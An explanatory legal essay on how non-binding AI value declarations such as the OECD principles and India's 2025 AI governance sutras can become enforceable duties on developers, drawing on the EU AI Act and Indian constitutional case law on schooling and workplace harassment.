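# How Non-Binding National AI Value Declarations Become Enforceable Duties on Developers

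## What value declarations are and how they can come to bind developers

Governments and international organisations have published many texts that state which values artificial intelligence (AI) should serve, such as dignity, fairness, privacy and transparency. Most of these texts carry no penalty, so a company that builds AI can ignore them without breaking any law. Some of the same values appear in rules that a regulator can enforce with a fine, and legal scholars have begun to study how values from non-binding texts become part of enforceable rules.

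In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted a set of principles for AI in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. The principle on transparency begins, "AI Actors should commit to transparency and responsible disclosure regarding AI systems." An AI actor is anyone with an active part in the life of an AI system, including the company that develops it. A company that makes no such commitment faces no consequence under the OECD text.

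The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a rule on the same subject. *Article 50*, in the current wording published by the European Commission, requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to make sure that the output carries a machine-readable mark and can be detected as artificial. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, wherever the provider is based. OpenAI therefore owes this duty for ChatGPT, although it is an American company. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and on 2 December 2026 it extended to systems that were already on the market before August.

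The OECD text is a value declaration, an official text that states the values AI should serve but sets no penalty for ignoring them. Value declarations are a kind of soft law, meaning norms that guide conduct but are not legally binding in themselves. The AI Act is hard law, meaning rules whose breach a court or regulator can sanction. Hardening is the process by which the content of soft law becomes hard law. It can make a norm justiciable, meaning that a court can decide cases on it and enforce it. The duty-bearer is the person or company that must do what a norm requires. The duty-bearer of most interest here is the developer, a company that trains an AI model or supplies it to others (the AI Act's "provider" is close to this).

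Lawyers disagree on where soft law begins. Rochel (2022), in *Learning from the Ethics of AI*, coded 41 sets of AI guidelines by issuer and possible legal effects, and concluded that how many count as soft law depends on the theory of international law one starts from. There is more agreement on why governments use soft law. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argue that states, firms and activists often prefer softer arrangements because softness has advantages of its own, so when a text is vague and non-binding, its drafters usually intended it to be.

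### Three scales of legal force

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) replaces the two-way distinction between "soft" and "hard" law with three scales that can vary independently.

Obligation is how firmly a rule binds those it covers. The weakest texts expressly deny any intention to bind. Next come recommendations and guidelines, then clauses that only exhort (such as a promise to "endeavor" to do something), then duties with escape clauses, and finally unconditional duties.

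Precision is how exactly a rule defines the conduct it requires. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is more precise than "Do not drive recklessly," because under the second rule someone has to decide afterwards what was reckless.

Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts and agencies, have to interpret and apply a rule and settle disputes about it. It ranges from political bargaining to courts that private persons can petition directly and whose decisions are binding.

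Abbott and colleagues built the scales for agreements between states, but they take the ordinary domestic statute as their model of hard law, so the scales also work for clauses about companies. The two transparency clauses score as follows.

| Scale | OECD principle: AI actors "should commit to transparency" | AI Act, Article 50(2): providers "shall ensure" that output carries a machine-readable mark |
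|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Low. The OECD classes all its Recommendations as not legally binding. | High. The duty is statutory, with exceptions for standard editing and for some uses against crime. |
| Precision | Low. There is no test of when a company has committed enough. | Medium to high. A mark is either there or not, but how robust it must be depends on cost and technical feasibility. |
| Delegation | Low. An OECD committee reports on implementation every few years, and nobody rules on a complaint against a company. | High. National authorities enforce the duty, and courts can review their fines. |

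The last cell is based on Article 99 of the Act, which the reference site RGPD reproduces as *Article 99 Penalties*. The article requires member states to give a company an effective judicial remedy against a fine, and lets those states have their courts impose the fines.

The OECD principle as a whole is a little more precise than its low score suggests. Its opening sentence is vague, but it later includes a more definite item, that AI actors should make people aware of their interactions with AI systems, including at work. Article 50(1) of the AI Act obliges providers to do almost the same thing by designing chatbots and similar systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Two texts can therefore have nearly the same content but very different legal force. Abbott and colleagues insist on separating precision from legal force, and observe that an explicitly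 non-binding declaration could match a statute word for word.

Of the three scales, they give obligation the most weight, then delegation, then precision. They rank precision last because a vague rule can be very effective if somebody has authority over its meaning. Their example is the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, which prohibits "conspiracies in restraint of trade" and leaves the courts to work out, case by case, what that covers. Where no such body exists, the parties the norm is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves. This matters a great deal for AI because value declarations often use words such as "fairness" and "human-centred", which are about as vague as law gets. Each developer decides what "fairness" requires of it unless a regulator has authority to interpret the word, in which case the vagueness gives the regulator wide power over developers. *The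 Concept of International Delegation* makes the related point that high precision can be a sign of low delegation, because a drafter who settles every detail leaves little for a third party to decide.

A high score does not guarantee that a rule changes behaviour. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could study separately whether harder rules increase it. A more precise rule is also not always stricter. For example, a driver who would normally do 50 miles per hour and takes "slowly" to mean 40 will slow down for a sign reading "drive slowly" but not for a limit of 55.

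Hardening does not have to raise all three scores at once. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was a binding treaty, but most of its commitments were general and no independent body oversaw them. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added detailed rules. A non-compliance procedure was added later, but it did not let a third party decide disputes. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was explicitly aspirational, and states later put much of its content into a binding covenant with modest institutions of its own. Legal force can also fall, as it did when states moved from fixed to floating exchange rates.

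### Five routes from declaration to duty

The content of a declaration can become a duty on a developer in at least five ways.

1. A court reads the declaration into a right or duty that already exists. A judge who has to decide whether a company took reasonable care can look at official AI guidance to see what care involves, and Danov, in *Problems of AI Regulation*, regards soft law as an important aid to judges in interpretation.
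2. A court makes interim rules. Where the legislature has passed nothing, a court with wide enough powers can write rules itself and order people to follow them until a statute arrives, as India's Supreme Court did for private employers.
3. A legislature enacts the content. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, traces the AI Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019.
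4. A regulator turns the value into a test for market access. The developer has to show that its model meets the value before the public may use it, as in China, and the threat of refusal can matter more to the company than a fine would.
5. A contract or consumer law makes a promise enforceable. The World Bank's policies on environmental assessment and indigenous peoples become legally binding when the bank writes them into a loan agreement, as Abbott and colleagues point out, and a company that publicly promises to honour a value and then does not may have deceived its customers.

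Some of these routes need no new penalty, because negligence, contract and consumer law already have remedies and the declaration only has to connect with one of them. A sanction link is a connection between a non-binding text and a penalty that already exists in another law, a licence or a contract. It is probably quicker to make than a statute, but it is also easier to lose, since a buyer can drop a clause from the next contract and a promise goes unenforced if nobody sues over it.

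Many declarations take none of the five routes. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* describes regulators' normative initiatives around the world as mostly ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, and the EU as the one that chose binding rules instead. Pasqua stresses the movement from soft to hard law, but also lists countries that still rely mainly on voluntary texts, including Australia, whose eight AI ethics principles date from 2019.

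Pasqua and Danov disagree about whether this counts as a failure. Pasqua treats soft law as useful for testing ideas but weak on enforcement, so firms may ignore it when commercial pressure is strong. Danov argues that soft law on AI is a lasting form of regulation rather than a stage before hard law. Article 50 gives Danov some support. The European Commission has approved a voluntary code of practice on how to mark and label AI content. Companies that sign the code can rely on it to show that they comply, while those that don't must prove compliance in some other way and may receive more requests for information. Soft law therefore keeps a permanent role here alongside hard law. But the code influences companies mainly because the statute behind it carries a fine, which fits Pasqua's point that soft law is weak on enforcement.

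### Why a duty on a company needs an extra legal step

Most declarations address the state, partly because governments write them. When governments meet in an international organisation, they make commitments to one another, and companies are not parties. The OECD recommends that the governments adhering to its text "promote and implement" the principles, and merely "calls on" AI actors to do likewise. The OECD can also adopt legally binding Decisions, but these bind its member countries, so even if the text were binding, a developer would have no duty under it until some country passed a law. JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI rules, concludes that whether AI actors have to comply with the OECD principles, and how far, depends on how each adhering state implements them.

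Constitutions have a similar gap. They mainly create and limit public power, so constitutional values normally apply to the state. The clearest example is a directive principle, a constitutional goal for the state that courts may not directly enforce in most constitutions that have one. A norm has "horizontal effect" if it binds companies or individuals as well as the state, which few declarations do from the start.

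*Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), written for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, explains a proposal for a legal framework on AI and pairs each right with the obligations that would serve it. One is the right to know that one is interacting with an AI system rather than a human. The matching obligation is that member states should require those who deploy AI to tell people so. Anyone relying on this right therefore depends first on the state to impose the requirement, and then on the company to comply.

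A value declaration may not lead to a duty on developers. The state may do nothing, or may bind only its own agencies (several obligations in the Council of Europe proposal concern the AI that governments themselves buy and use). It may also place the duty on someone other than the developer. The Council of Europe proposal would require the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to inform people, while the AI Act requires the provider to build the notice into the design. For a developer that sells a model to other businesses, this choice determines whether the developer or its customers must comply.

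Some texts address companies directly. Leslie and colleagues mention the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out companies' responsibility to respect human rights across their operations, products and services. The European Commission published the expert group's guidelines online as *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). They end with an assessment list meant mainly for developers and deployers, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Neither text is binding. To bind a developer, a norm must both apply to the developer and have legal force, and a text can have one without the other.

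Two questions apply to any declaration, whether a clause in India's constitution or a pledge at the White House: whom did its content end up binding, and which words or institutions made it binding? A value can become law without binding developers, for instance when the statute covers only ministries. The second question is harder to answer. Pasqua traces the AI Act to the 2019 guidelines largely because their content is similar, but two texts can also be similar because both borrowed from older law. Abbott and colleagues describe a comparable difficulty with compliance, since people follow rules to protect their reputation, or in the hope that others will do the same, as well as because the rules are law. Comparing places that have similarly worded declarations but different courts and regulators partly addresses this problem.

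## India's right to education: from directive principle to statute

India's constitution, in force since January 1950, separates legally enforceable rights from policy goals. Part III lists fundamental rights, such as equality before the law and the right to life, and a person whose rights the state violates can petition the Supreme Court directly. Part IV lists the directive principles, including a living wage, better public health and free schooling. Article 37 bars courts from enforcing these principles, but describes them as "fundamental in the governance of the country" and gives the state a duty to apply them in making laws. The drafters took this idea from Ireland, whose constitution has a similar list in Article 45.

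Article 37 was a compromise. In *The Expectations and Challenges of Judicial Enforcement of Social Rights*, Muralidhar describes a dispute between drafters who wanted a strong social programme in the constitution and drafters who thought courts could not possibly enforce one. Schooling was part of that dispute. In the Supreme Court judgment *Anjuman Ishaat-e-Taleem Trust vs. The State of Maharashtra & Others*, Justice Datta (2025) recounts that several members of the Constituent Assembly, the body that wrote the constitution, argued for an enforceable right to education because other rights mean little without it. Members who worried about the new country's money and administrative capacity won the argument.

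The result was the original Article 45, which said the state had to "endeavour to provide, within a period of ten years", free and compulsory education for all children up to the age of fourteen. The obligation was weak, since the state had only to endeavour, and Article 37 ruled out delegation to the courts. But the goal was precise, with an age limit and a date. Datta believes that no other directive principle had a date. According to Kothari's *Social Rights and the Indian Constitution* (2005), K. T. Shah, a member of the assembly, favoured a time limit after which every directive principle would become justiciable. The assembly attached no consequence to missing the deadline in Article 45.

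The deadline passed in January 1960. Kothari cites an estimate that about 90 million of India's 179 million children aged six to fourteen did not go to school in 1991.

### How directive principles became useful in court

*State of Madras v. Champakam Dorairajan* (1951) concerned college places that the state of Madras reserved by caste and community. Lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take account of Article 46, a directive principle on the educational interests of weaker groups. The judges refused, holding that directive principles rank below fundamental rights. Parliament amended the constitution the same year to allow such reservations. Sibal's *From 'niti' to 'nyaya'* describes similar exchanges over the next two decades, in which the Court struck down land reform and nationalisation laws for violating fundamental rights and Parliament amended the constitution to save them.

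*Kesavananda Bharati* (1973) changed the relationship between directive principles and fundamental rights. Parliament had added Article 31C, which shielded laws that pursued two economic directive principles from challenge under certain fundamental rights. The Court upheld the shield but kept its power to check whether a law really pursued those principles. It also held that Parliament may not amend away the constitution's "basic structure". Several judges wrote that directive principles and fundamental rights supplement each other, with the principles as the ends and the rights as the means.

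Three years later, during the Emergency, when Indira Gandhi's government suspended many civil liberties, Parliament extended the protection to laws pursuing any directive principle. The Court struck down the extension in *Minerva Mills Ltd. and Ors. Vs. Union of India (UOI) and Ors*. Chief Justice Chandrachud (1980) held for the majority that the balance between Parts III and IV is part of the Constitution's basic structure, so neither may take absolute priority.

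After that, a government could rely on a directive principle to defend a law that limited a right, and a judge could rely on one to interpret a right, but nobody could win a case on a directive principle alone. *Justiciability of ESC Rights*, a study of Indian case law on economic, social and cultural rights, gives the example of a petitioner who asked the Court around 1990 to enforce prohibition, basing the claim entirely on Article 47, the directive on public health. The Court did not entertain the plea.

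Schooling had to be tied to a fundamental right, and the obvious candidate was Article 21, which protects life and personal liberty. The Court read that article broadly from 1978, and by 1981 it had held that "life" means life with dignity, including adequate food, clothing and shelter and facilities for reading and writing.

### The deadline argument

The cases that established the right to schooling were about fees at medical and engineering colleges. *Mohini Jain* (1992) concerned capitation fees, the large payments that private colleges demanded in return for a place. Two judges held that the right to education flows directly from the right to life and covers all levels of education, and that a state makes a private college its agent in fulfilling that right when it recognises the college. A college that charged capitation fees therefore denied students a constitutional right.

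Private colleges challenged *Mohini Jain* in *Unni Krishnan* (1993), and five judges reconsidered it. Justice Jeevan Reddy's lead opinion kept the right to education but narrowed it. Taken literally, *Mohini Jain* would have let any citizen demand that the state build enough medical colleges. Reddy held that every child has a right to free education until fourteen, after which the right depends on what the state can afford.

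Reddy reasoned that the time limit in Article 45 must mean something, because no other article in Part IV had one. By the Court's count, 44 years had passed, more than four times the period allowed. Reddy asked whether the state could still rely on the word "endeavour" and on Article 37, or whether so much delay had turned the obligation into an enforceable right. He also argued that the state could not cite a lack of money, because Article 45 did not contain the "economic capacity" limit found in Article 41, which also mentions education. He added that governments had favoured higher education at the expense of primary schools.

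This is less conclusive than it looks, because missing a deadline does not repeal Article 37, and Reddy put the crucial step as a question. The decision formally rested on Article 21, under which education is part of the right to life because of its "inherent fundamental importance". The judges explained that they used the directive principles only to settle how far the right extends, and they warned that other directive principles do not automatically become part of Article 21. On that account, the right came from Article 21, while the expired deadline helped to fix its content at free schooling up to age fourteen and made the state's excuses hard to accept.

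The judgment also did very little for children out of school. Kothari points out that the Court set no steps or timetable for enforcing the right, probably because the litigation was about professional colleges. By contrast, in a 2001 case on hunger, the same Court ordered state governments to serve cooked school meals and set minimum calories and deadlines.

The Court's concrete orders in *Unni Krishnan* applied to private colleges. Each professional college had to offer at least half its places at government-college fees. It could charge more for the rest, up to a ceiling, and had to fill all places by merit. The Court told every authority that recognised or affiliated colleges to make these terms a condition of approval. This created a sanction link, because a college that refused could lose the recognition on which its degrees depended. But the scheme was only loosely connected to Article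 45, which was about young children, and no legislature had voted for it.

The duties that the Court's scheme placed on private colleges lasted nine years. In *T.M.A. Pai Foundation* (2002), an eleven-judge bench overruled the scheme, holding that it unreasonably restricted the colleges' freedom of occupation. The bench left in place the child's right to free schooling and the state's duty to provide it, and Kothari reads the judgment as confirming that right.

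### The amendment and the 25% quota

A government bill of 1997 proposed adding the right to education to the constitution. Its statement of reasons noted that India had not met Article 45's ten-year goal after fifty years. Parliament passed the change in 2002 as the 86th Amendment. The new Article 21A, in Part III, requires the state to provide free and compulsory education to all children aged six to fourteen "in such manner as the State may, by law, determine". The amendment also gave parents a duty to provide their children with opportunities for education.

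The Court's version of the right had covered every child up to fourteen, but Parliament's left out children under six. Parliament returned them to Part IV, under a rewritten Article 45 on early childhood care that has no deadline.

Article 21A took effect only in April 2010, together with the Right of Children to Free and Compulsory Education Act 2009. The Act put a lasting duty on private parties. Under section 12(1)(c), a private school that receives no state aid must give at least 25% of its Class I places to children from poor and disadvantaged groups in the neighbourhood, and must teach them free until they finish elementary school. The state reimburses the school for either the state's own cost per child or the school's actual fee, whichever is lower. If the state spends 2,000 rupees a month on a pupil and the school charges 5,000, the school receives 2,000 and bears the remaining 3,000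 itself.

The education ministry defended the 25% quota with census data. The Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the official categories for groups that have long suffered exclusion, made up 24.4% of the population, and an official estimate put poverty at 37.2%. Officials argued that a smaller quota would be a token and would leave the children admitted under it isolated in class. The quota starts in Class I, or in pre-school if the school has one, so that children grow up together and the whole school becomes mixed after eight years.

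Private schools challenged the quota, relying on the same freedom of occupation argument that had defeated the college scheme. In 2012 two of three judges upheld the quota. They reasoned that Article 21A lets the state choose how to provide schooling, that a law may limit a fundamental right if the limit is reasonable and serves a directive principle, and that *T.M.A. Pai* concerned higher education. The dissenting judge would have made the quota voluntary, reasoning that citizens who run a school without public money have no constitutional duty to take over the state's welfare work.

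Five judges returned to the question in *Pramati* (2014). They agreed with the dissenter that the duty in Article 21A falls on the state and not on private unaided schools. But they held that the article also lets the state decide by law how to meet that duty, including by enlisting private schools. The judges then exempted every minority school, meaning one set up by a religious or linguistic minority under Article 30. They feared that compulsory admission of outsiders could destroy such a school's character.

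| Type of school | Bound by the Act after the 2012 judgment? | Bound after *Pramati* (2014)? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-minority, with state aid | Yes | Yes |
| Non-minority, without aid | Yes | Yes |
| Minority, with state aid | Yes | No |
| Minority, without aid | No | No |

In September 2025 Judges Datta and Manmohan doubted the exemption. They mainly criticized the *Pramati* judges for discussing only the section on admissions and yet freeing minority schools from the whole Act, including its rules on teachers' qualifications and buildings. The 2014 bench could instead have kept a narrower quota, for poor children of the school's own community. Datta also cites a 2021 study by the National Commission for Protection of Child Rights, a government body, which found that about 85% of minority schools had obtained that status after 2006. He takes this as a sign that schools seek minority status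 to escape the Act. The timing only partly supports this, since the count begins three years before Parliament passed the Act.

A two-judge bench cannot overrule a five-judge one, so the judges asked the Chief Justice to consider a larger bench and left minority schools exempt in the meantime. Some judges on the Court do not welcome a review. In December 2025 another bench ordered an NGO to pay 100,000 rupees for a petition challenging the 2014 ruling, as The Leaflet's *Grossest abuse* reports, and the judges said they were "enraged", according to The Pioneer's *SC slaps Rs 1 lakh costs on NGO* (2025).

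### How far schools obey the quota

The evidence suggests that compliance is poor. In June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the central government and the state of Punjab to answer a petition alleging that Punjab had not effectively implemented the Act for nearly fifteen years. The Pioneer's *SC issues Notice to Centre, Punjab on plea alleging non-implementation of RTE* (2026) reports that, by the state's earlier account, private schools had admitted a little over 450 children from poor families. A school with forty children in Class I must reserve ten places, so 450 children would fill the quota at only 45 such schools, and Punjab has thousands of private schools. Even as a single year's intake, 450 would be a small fraction of what the Act requires.

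These are a litigant's allegations and an incomplete official number, and Punjab may be an unusually bad case. The judges suggested that the petitioner survey at least one district, which implies that neither side had reliable figures. The petitioner also wants a public dashboard of seats and admissions, and the lack of one suggests that officials have not monitored the quota closely.

The 2021 study found that only 8.76% of pupils in minority schools, which are exempt from the Act, came from disadvantaged groups. Datta regards this as a drawback of the exemption. The figure is only rough evidence without the same figure for schools that the Act binds, but it suggests that few private schools would reach 25% voluntarily.

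Several states had made primary education compulsory by statute before 2009, but Kothari reports that those laws went unenforced, partly for lack of money and administrative capacity. Worries about both had kept schooling out of Part III of the Constitution in the 1940s.

### Why schooling and not the civil code

Under Article 44, which comes just before Article 45 in Part IV, the state shall endeavour to secure a uniform civil code throughout India. The code would replace the separate laws of marriage, divorce and inheritance for Hindus, Muslims, Christians and others with a single law. Both articles use the verb "endeavour", and Article 37 applies equally to both, but Article 44 has no deadline. In 1985 the Supreme Court regretted that Article 44 had remained a dead letter. Parliament passed no national code in the constitution's first 75 years, although the state of Uttarakhand enacted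 a uniform code for its own residents in 2024.

The deadline is the most visible difference between the texts. Without one, nobody can say exactly when a government has broken its promise. Reddy based an argument on the deadline, and the government measured the country's failure against it in its reasons for the 1997 bill.

But the deadline cannot be the whole explanation. Sibal lists several other directive principles that the Court has read into fundamental rights, including those on public health and the environment, and none of them had a deadline. The deadline was not sufficient either, since it had passed 32 years before the Court recognised a right to education in *Mohini Jain*. It may have mattered about as much that the education directive had no clause about resources. In a 1996 child labour case, the Court declined to order governments to find a job for an adult in each affected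 family, noting that the right to work in Article 41 holds only within the state's economic capacity.

The biggest difference between free schooling and a uniform civil code is probably what a judge would have to do. Schooling benefits the child who claims it, so it fits inside a right to life with dignity. A uniform code would change the family law of millions of people who have not asked for a change, and many of them would defend their present law as a matter of religious freedom. A court would also have to write the code or order Parliament to write it. The two judges who decided *Mohini Jain* faced this in 1995 in *Sarla Mudgal*, a case about Hindu husbands who converted to Islam to take a second wife. They had turned one directive principle into a right three years before, but they only urged the government to take a fresh look at Article 44. A deadline would not have removed the opposition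 to a uniform code, because opponents object to the goal itself, whereas opposition to free schooling was mostly about cost.

### Did the judges take over the legislature's job?

The drafters considered an enforceable right to education and rejected it, and Article 37 explicitly records their decision. On one view, the judges in *Mohini Jain* and *Unni Krishnan* therefore amended the constitution without the power to do so. Sibal reports the more general criticism that unelected judges encroach on elected bodies and may lack the expertise for the decisions they make. Kothari adds a concern about courts' capacity, since social rights cost money and affect many competing interests, while courts hear one dispute at a time. The legal scholar Upendra Baxi, whom Kothari quotes, also objects that the *Unni Krishnan* judges avoided having to justify a large innovation by presenting it as a routine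 application of old doctrine.

The judges replied that Article 37 also imposes a duty, which legislatures had neglected for four decades, and that the court was only pointing to the constitution's priorities, not setting the government's. This reply is a bit weak, because the drafters had left it to voters to punish that neglect.

Parliament's later actions are a better answer. It had reversed the Court by amendment many times since 1951 and could have done so again. Instead, in 2002 it put the right into Part III, with a narrower age range. When the Court held in *T.M.A. Pai* and a later case that the state could not nominate students to private colleges, Parliament overrode it with a 2005 amendment allowing special provisions for admitting disadvantaged groups. Parliament therefore decided the outcome both times. Its approval of the 1993 ruling shows only that it was content with the result,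 not that the Court had the authority to act.

It is also unclear how far the Court was responsible for the amendment. Datta describes it as the culmination of the judges' efforts, but he is a judge of the same Court. Kothari gives much of the credit to a campaign by activists and educationists, and the government had already promised universal schooling by the end of the century in its 1986 national policy. The rulings may have hastened an amendment that would have passed anyway.

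The objection is strongest against the college scheme, which judges wrote for private parties on their own authority, as they did again for employers in *Vishaka* (1997). It barely applies to the school quota, because Parliament voted for the quota and the judges who upheld it treated it as allowed but not required by the constitution.

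## India's court-made rules for private employers, and the petitions for similar rules on AI

Before *Vishaka*, the Supreme Court had already given private companies duties that no statute contained, in cases about a gas leak and asbestos dust.

### Gas and asbestos

In 1985 the lawyer M. C. Mehta petitioned the Supreme Court to close chemical plants that a private company, Shriram, ran in a crowded part of Delhi. While the case was pending, oleum gas escaped from one of the plants on 4 and 6 December. A legal aid board and the Delhi Bar Association then applied for compensation for the people the gas had harmed. They applied directly to the Court under Article 32, which allows petitions only to enforce fundamental rights, so the judges had to ask whether a private company can violate one.

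Most fundamental rights in India's Constitution bind only "the State", which Article 12 defines to include "other authorities". In *M.C. Mehta and Anr. Vs. Union of India & Ors* (1986), the applicants argued before the Supreme Court of India that the company Shriram was such an authority, because the government licensed and supervised its industry, lent it money and planned eventually to take over this kind of production. Chief Justice Bhagwati thought the argument plausible and was inclined to reject Shriram's warning that accepting it would kill off private enterprise. But he left the question open because the hearing had ended only four days before the judgment was due.

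The five judges turned to the law of accidents instead. Under the English rule in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1866), someone who keeps a dangerous thing on their land must pay if it escapes and does damage, with exceptions for natural disasters, acts of strangers and several other cases. Bhagwati held that these exceptions do not apply to companies engaged in hazardous activities, which must compensate everyone they harm even if they took all reasonable care. He reasoned that a company that profits from a hazardous activity should bear the cost, that only the company has the means to discover the hazards, and that victims cannot tell which part of the process injured them. He also wanted larger companies to pay more, to deter them.

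Indian lawyers call this absolute liability. It could apply to private companies at once, because accident law has always governed disputes between private parties and judges created much of it. But it applies only after someone has been hurt, and the victims still have to sue. The judges awarded no compensation and told the legal aid board to file claims in the ordinary courts within two months. In 1996 the Court relied on the rule in a case against industrial polluters. According to the summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, those firms had largely ignored the Court's orders from 1989 to 1992 to control and store their sludge.

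*Consumer Education and Research Centre* (1995) did rest on the constitution. An NGO from Ahmedabad petitioned for workers with asbestosis, a lung disease caused by asbestos dust. Three judges of the Supreme Court of India held that the right to life in Article 21 includes a worker's right to health, and cited directive principles on working conditions in support. According to *Healthy ruling*, a report in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, the judges ordered every company that made or traded in asbestos to compensate present and past employees who had the disease. Covering past employees mattered because lung cancer linked to asbestos usually appears 20 years or more after exposure, according to medical literature the court quoted at length.

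In 1995 the judges held that private employers, too, must obey directions that the Court issues under Articles 32 and 142 to protect the right to life, so they did not need to decide whether an asbestos company is part of the state. Article 142 lets the Court make any order necessary for "complete justice" in a case before it. The judges also relied on existing safety standards. According to an extract on elaw.in, an Indian legal website, they directed governments to review the permitted level of asbestos against international standards every ten years, and whenever the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, gave new directions. ILO recommendations are not binding, but after the ruling a new one could lead to a stricter limit for Indian factories.

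### How *Vishaka* bound private employers

In 1992, after the alleged gang rape of a social worker in a Rajasthan village, activists and NGOs petitioned the Supreme Court of India to protect women from sexual harassment at work, which no Indian statute specifically covered. The Court decided the case, *Vishaka & Ors. Vs. State of Rajasthan & Ors*, in 1997. Chief Justice Verma's judgment for the three judges is short, and its reasoning is easy to follow.

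He started from fundamental rights. Sexual harassment violates the right to equality in Articles 14 and 15 and the right to live with dignity in Article 21. It also violates the freedom to practise an occupation in Article 19(1)(g), because a woman cannot freely hold a job without a safe workplace.

Verma accepted that protecting women at work was primarily the job of the legislature and the executive. But he reasoned that civil and criminal law did not deal with harassment adequately and that a statute would take considerable time, so the Court would set rules to apply until one was passed.

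The Court took the content of the rules from the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women, which India had ratified in 1993. According to LSE's *Vishaka v State of Rajasthan*, the Court relied on Articles 11 and 24 of the convention and on General Recommendation 19. Article 11 requires states to end discrimination in employment but does not mention sexual harassment. The definition came from General Recommendation 19, a non-binding document issued by the UN committee that monitors the convention. Its list of unwelcome conduct includes physical contact, sexually coloured remarks, showing pornography and sexual demands. Verma's definition repeats this list almost word for word.

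A treaty the government ratifies does not become Indian law until Parliament legislates, which Article 253 empowers it to do. Verma avoided the need for legislation by relying on Article 51(c), a directive principle under which the state should foster respect for international law. He held that courts must read an international convention into the fundamental rights if it is consistent with them and no domestic law covers the subject. He also cited Article 42, the directive principle on humane working conditions. He used both principles to interpret fundamental rights, as the Court had used Article 45 on schooling.

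The government's Solicitor General helped work out the guidelines over several hearings and formally consented to them as rules for "employers and all others at the work places". The judgment names no lawyer for private employers.

Finally, Verma made the guidelines binding by declaring them law under Article 141, which obliges every other court in India to follow the law the Supreme Court declares. He said they would apply until Parliament legislated, and did not mention Article 142.

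The guidelines required every employer to publish a ban on sexual harassment and to set up a complaints procedure with time limits. Where a complaints committee was necessary, it needed a woman as chair, women as at least half of its members, and an outside party such as an NGO. Employers also had to report to the government on their compliance.

The guidelines also called for steps to put the ban into private companies' standing orders, the written conditions of employment that a 1946 Act requires of larger industrial employers. That Act already carried penalties, so a company could face one for a breach. But the eleventh guideline asked governments to consider measures "including legislation" to make private employers observe the rules. Although the order already covered "all work places", the judges probably knew that they had no inspectors. On the three scales of legal force, the guidelines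 scored high on obligation and fairly high on precision but low on delegation. No agency could fine an employer who ignored them, so a woman whose employer did nothing had to go to court.

### Fifteen years of poor compliance

Petitioners returned to the Court in 1999 to complain that employers and officials were ignoring the guidelines. In 2004 the judges ordered disciplinary authorities to treat a complaints committee's report as the findings of a formal inquiry, and told states to amend their rules on standing orders in the same way. In 2006 the judges still could not find out whether most offices had a committee, and they gave each state's Labour Commissioner the job of checking factories, shops and other businesses.

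The final judgment, *Medha Kotwal Lele and Others v. Union of India and Others* (Supreme Court of India, 2012), reviews the states' sworn statements one by one. Bihar, Manipur and Arunachal Pradesh each had a single complaints committee for the entire state. West Bengal had committees in 48 of its 56 departments, but only 34 of 156 directorates and 6 of 24 other institutions. Most states had amended the conduct rules for their own civil servants, but by the judges' reading, twenty states, including Delhi, had not amended the standing orders rules.

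The standing orders rules were the ones that applied to private industry, so the guidelines were weakest where the state was not the employer. The judgment gives no count of private firms with a committee, which suggests that nobody was keeping one. Justice Lodha concluded that officials and others followed the guidelines "in breach". He gave the states two more months to comply, explicitly extended the duties to professional bodies such as the Bar Council and the Medical Council, and sent future complaints to the High Courts.

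At that point a bill had been before Parliament since 2010. It became the Sexual Harassment of Women at Workplace Act in 2013 and took effect that December, sixteen years after *Vishaka*. The Act requires every employer with ten or more workers to set up an internal committee. Employers who don't can be fined up to 50,000 rupees, and repeat offenders can lose their business licence. The preamble cites the same fundamental rights and convention as Verma did, so the Court's reasoning clearly shaped the statute. It is harder to judge how much that reasoning hastened the statute. The upper house passed the bill in February 2013, two months after a gang rape in Delhi set off mass protests, and by then the guidelines had been in force for over fifteen years without Parliament passing a law.

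### The seven sutras

India's main value declaration on AI is much newer. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released it on 5 November 2025, according to The Tribune's *MeitY unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). It is the work of a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Ravindran, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *India AI Governance Guidelines*, set out seven principles, which they call sutras, a Sanskrit word for short maxims. They adapted the sutras from a report that a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, had written for the financial sector:

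1. Trust is the Foundation
2. People First
3. Innovation over Restraint
4. Fairness and Equity
5. Accountability
6. Understandable by Design
7. Safety, Resilience and Sustainability

Several sutras address companies as well as the state. Under the fifth, for example, AI developers and deployers "should remain visible and accountable". But none of the sutras is enforceable. Ravindran and colleagues recommend that companies adopt voluntary measures, such as codes of practice and self-certification, and they define such measures partly as not legally enforceable. They see no current need for a separate AI law because existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime cover many of the risks. They want regulators to avoid licensing and mandatory approvals "unless deemed necessary".

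The third sutra is unusual among AI principles because it ranks two goals: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." It is a tie-breaker, so it does not excuse harmful AI, but a company could cite it against almost any proposed duty whose benefits are uncertain. A judge who wanted to derive binding rules from the sutras, as Verma did from the women's convention, would have to explain why this one did not weigh against them.

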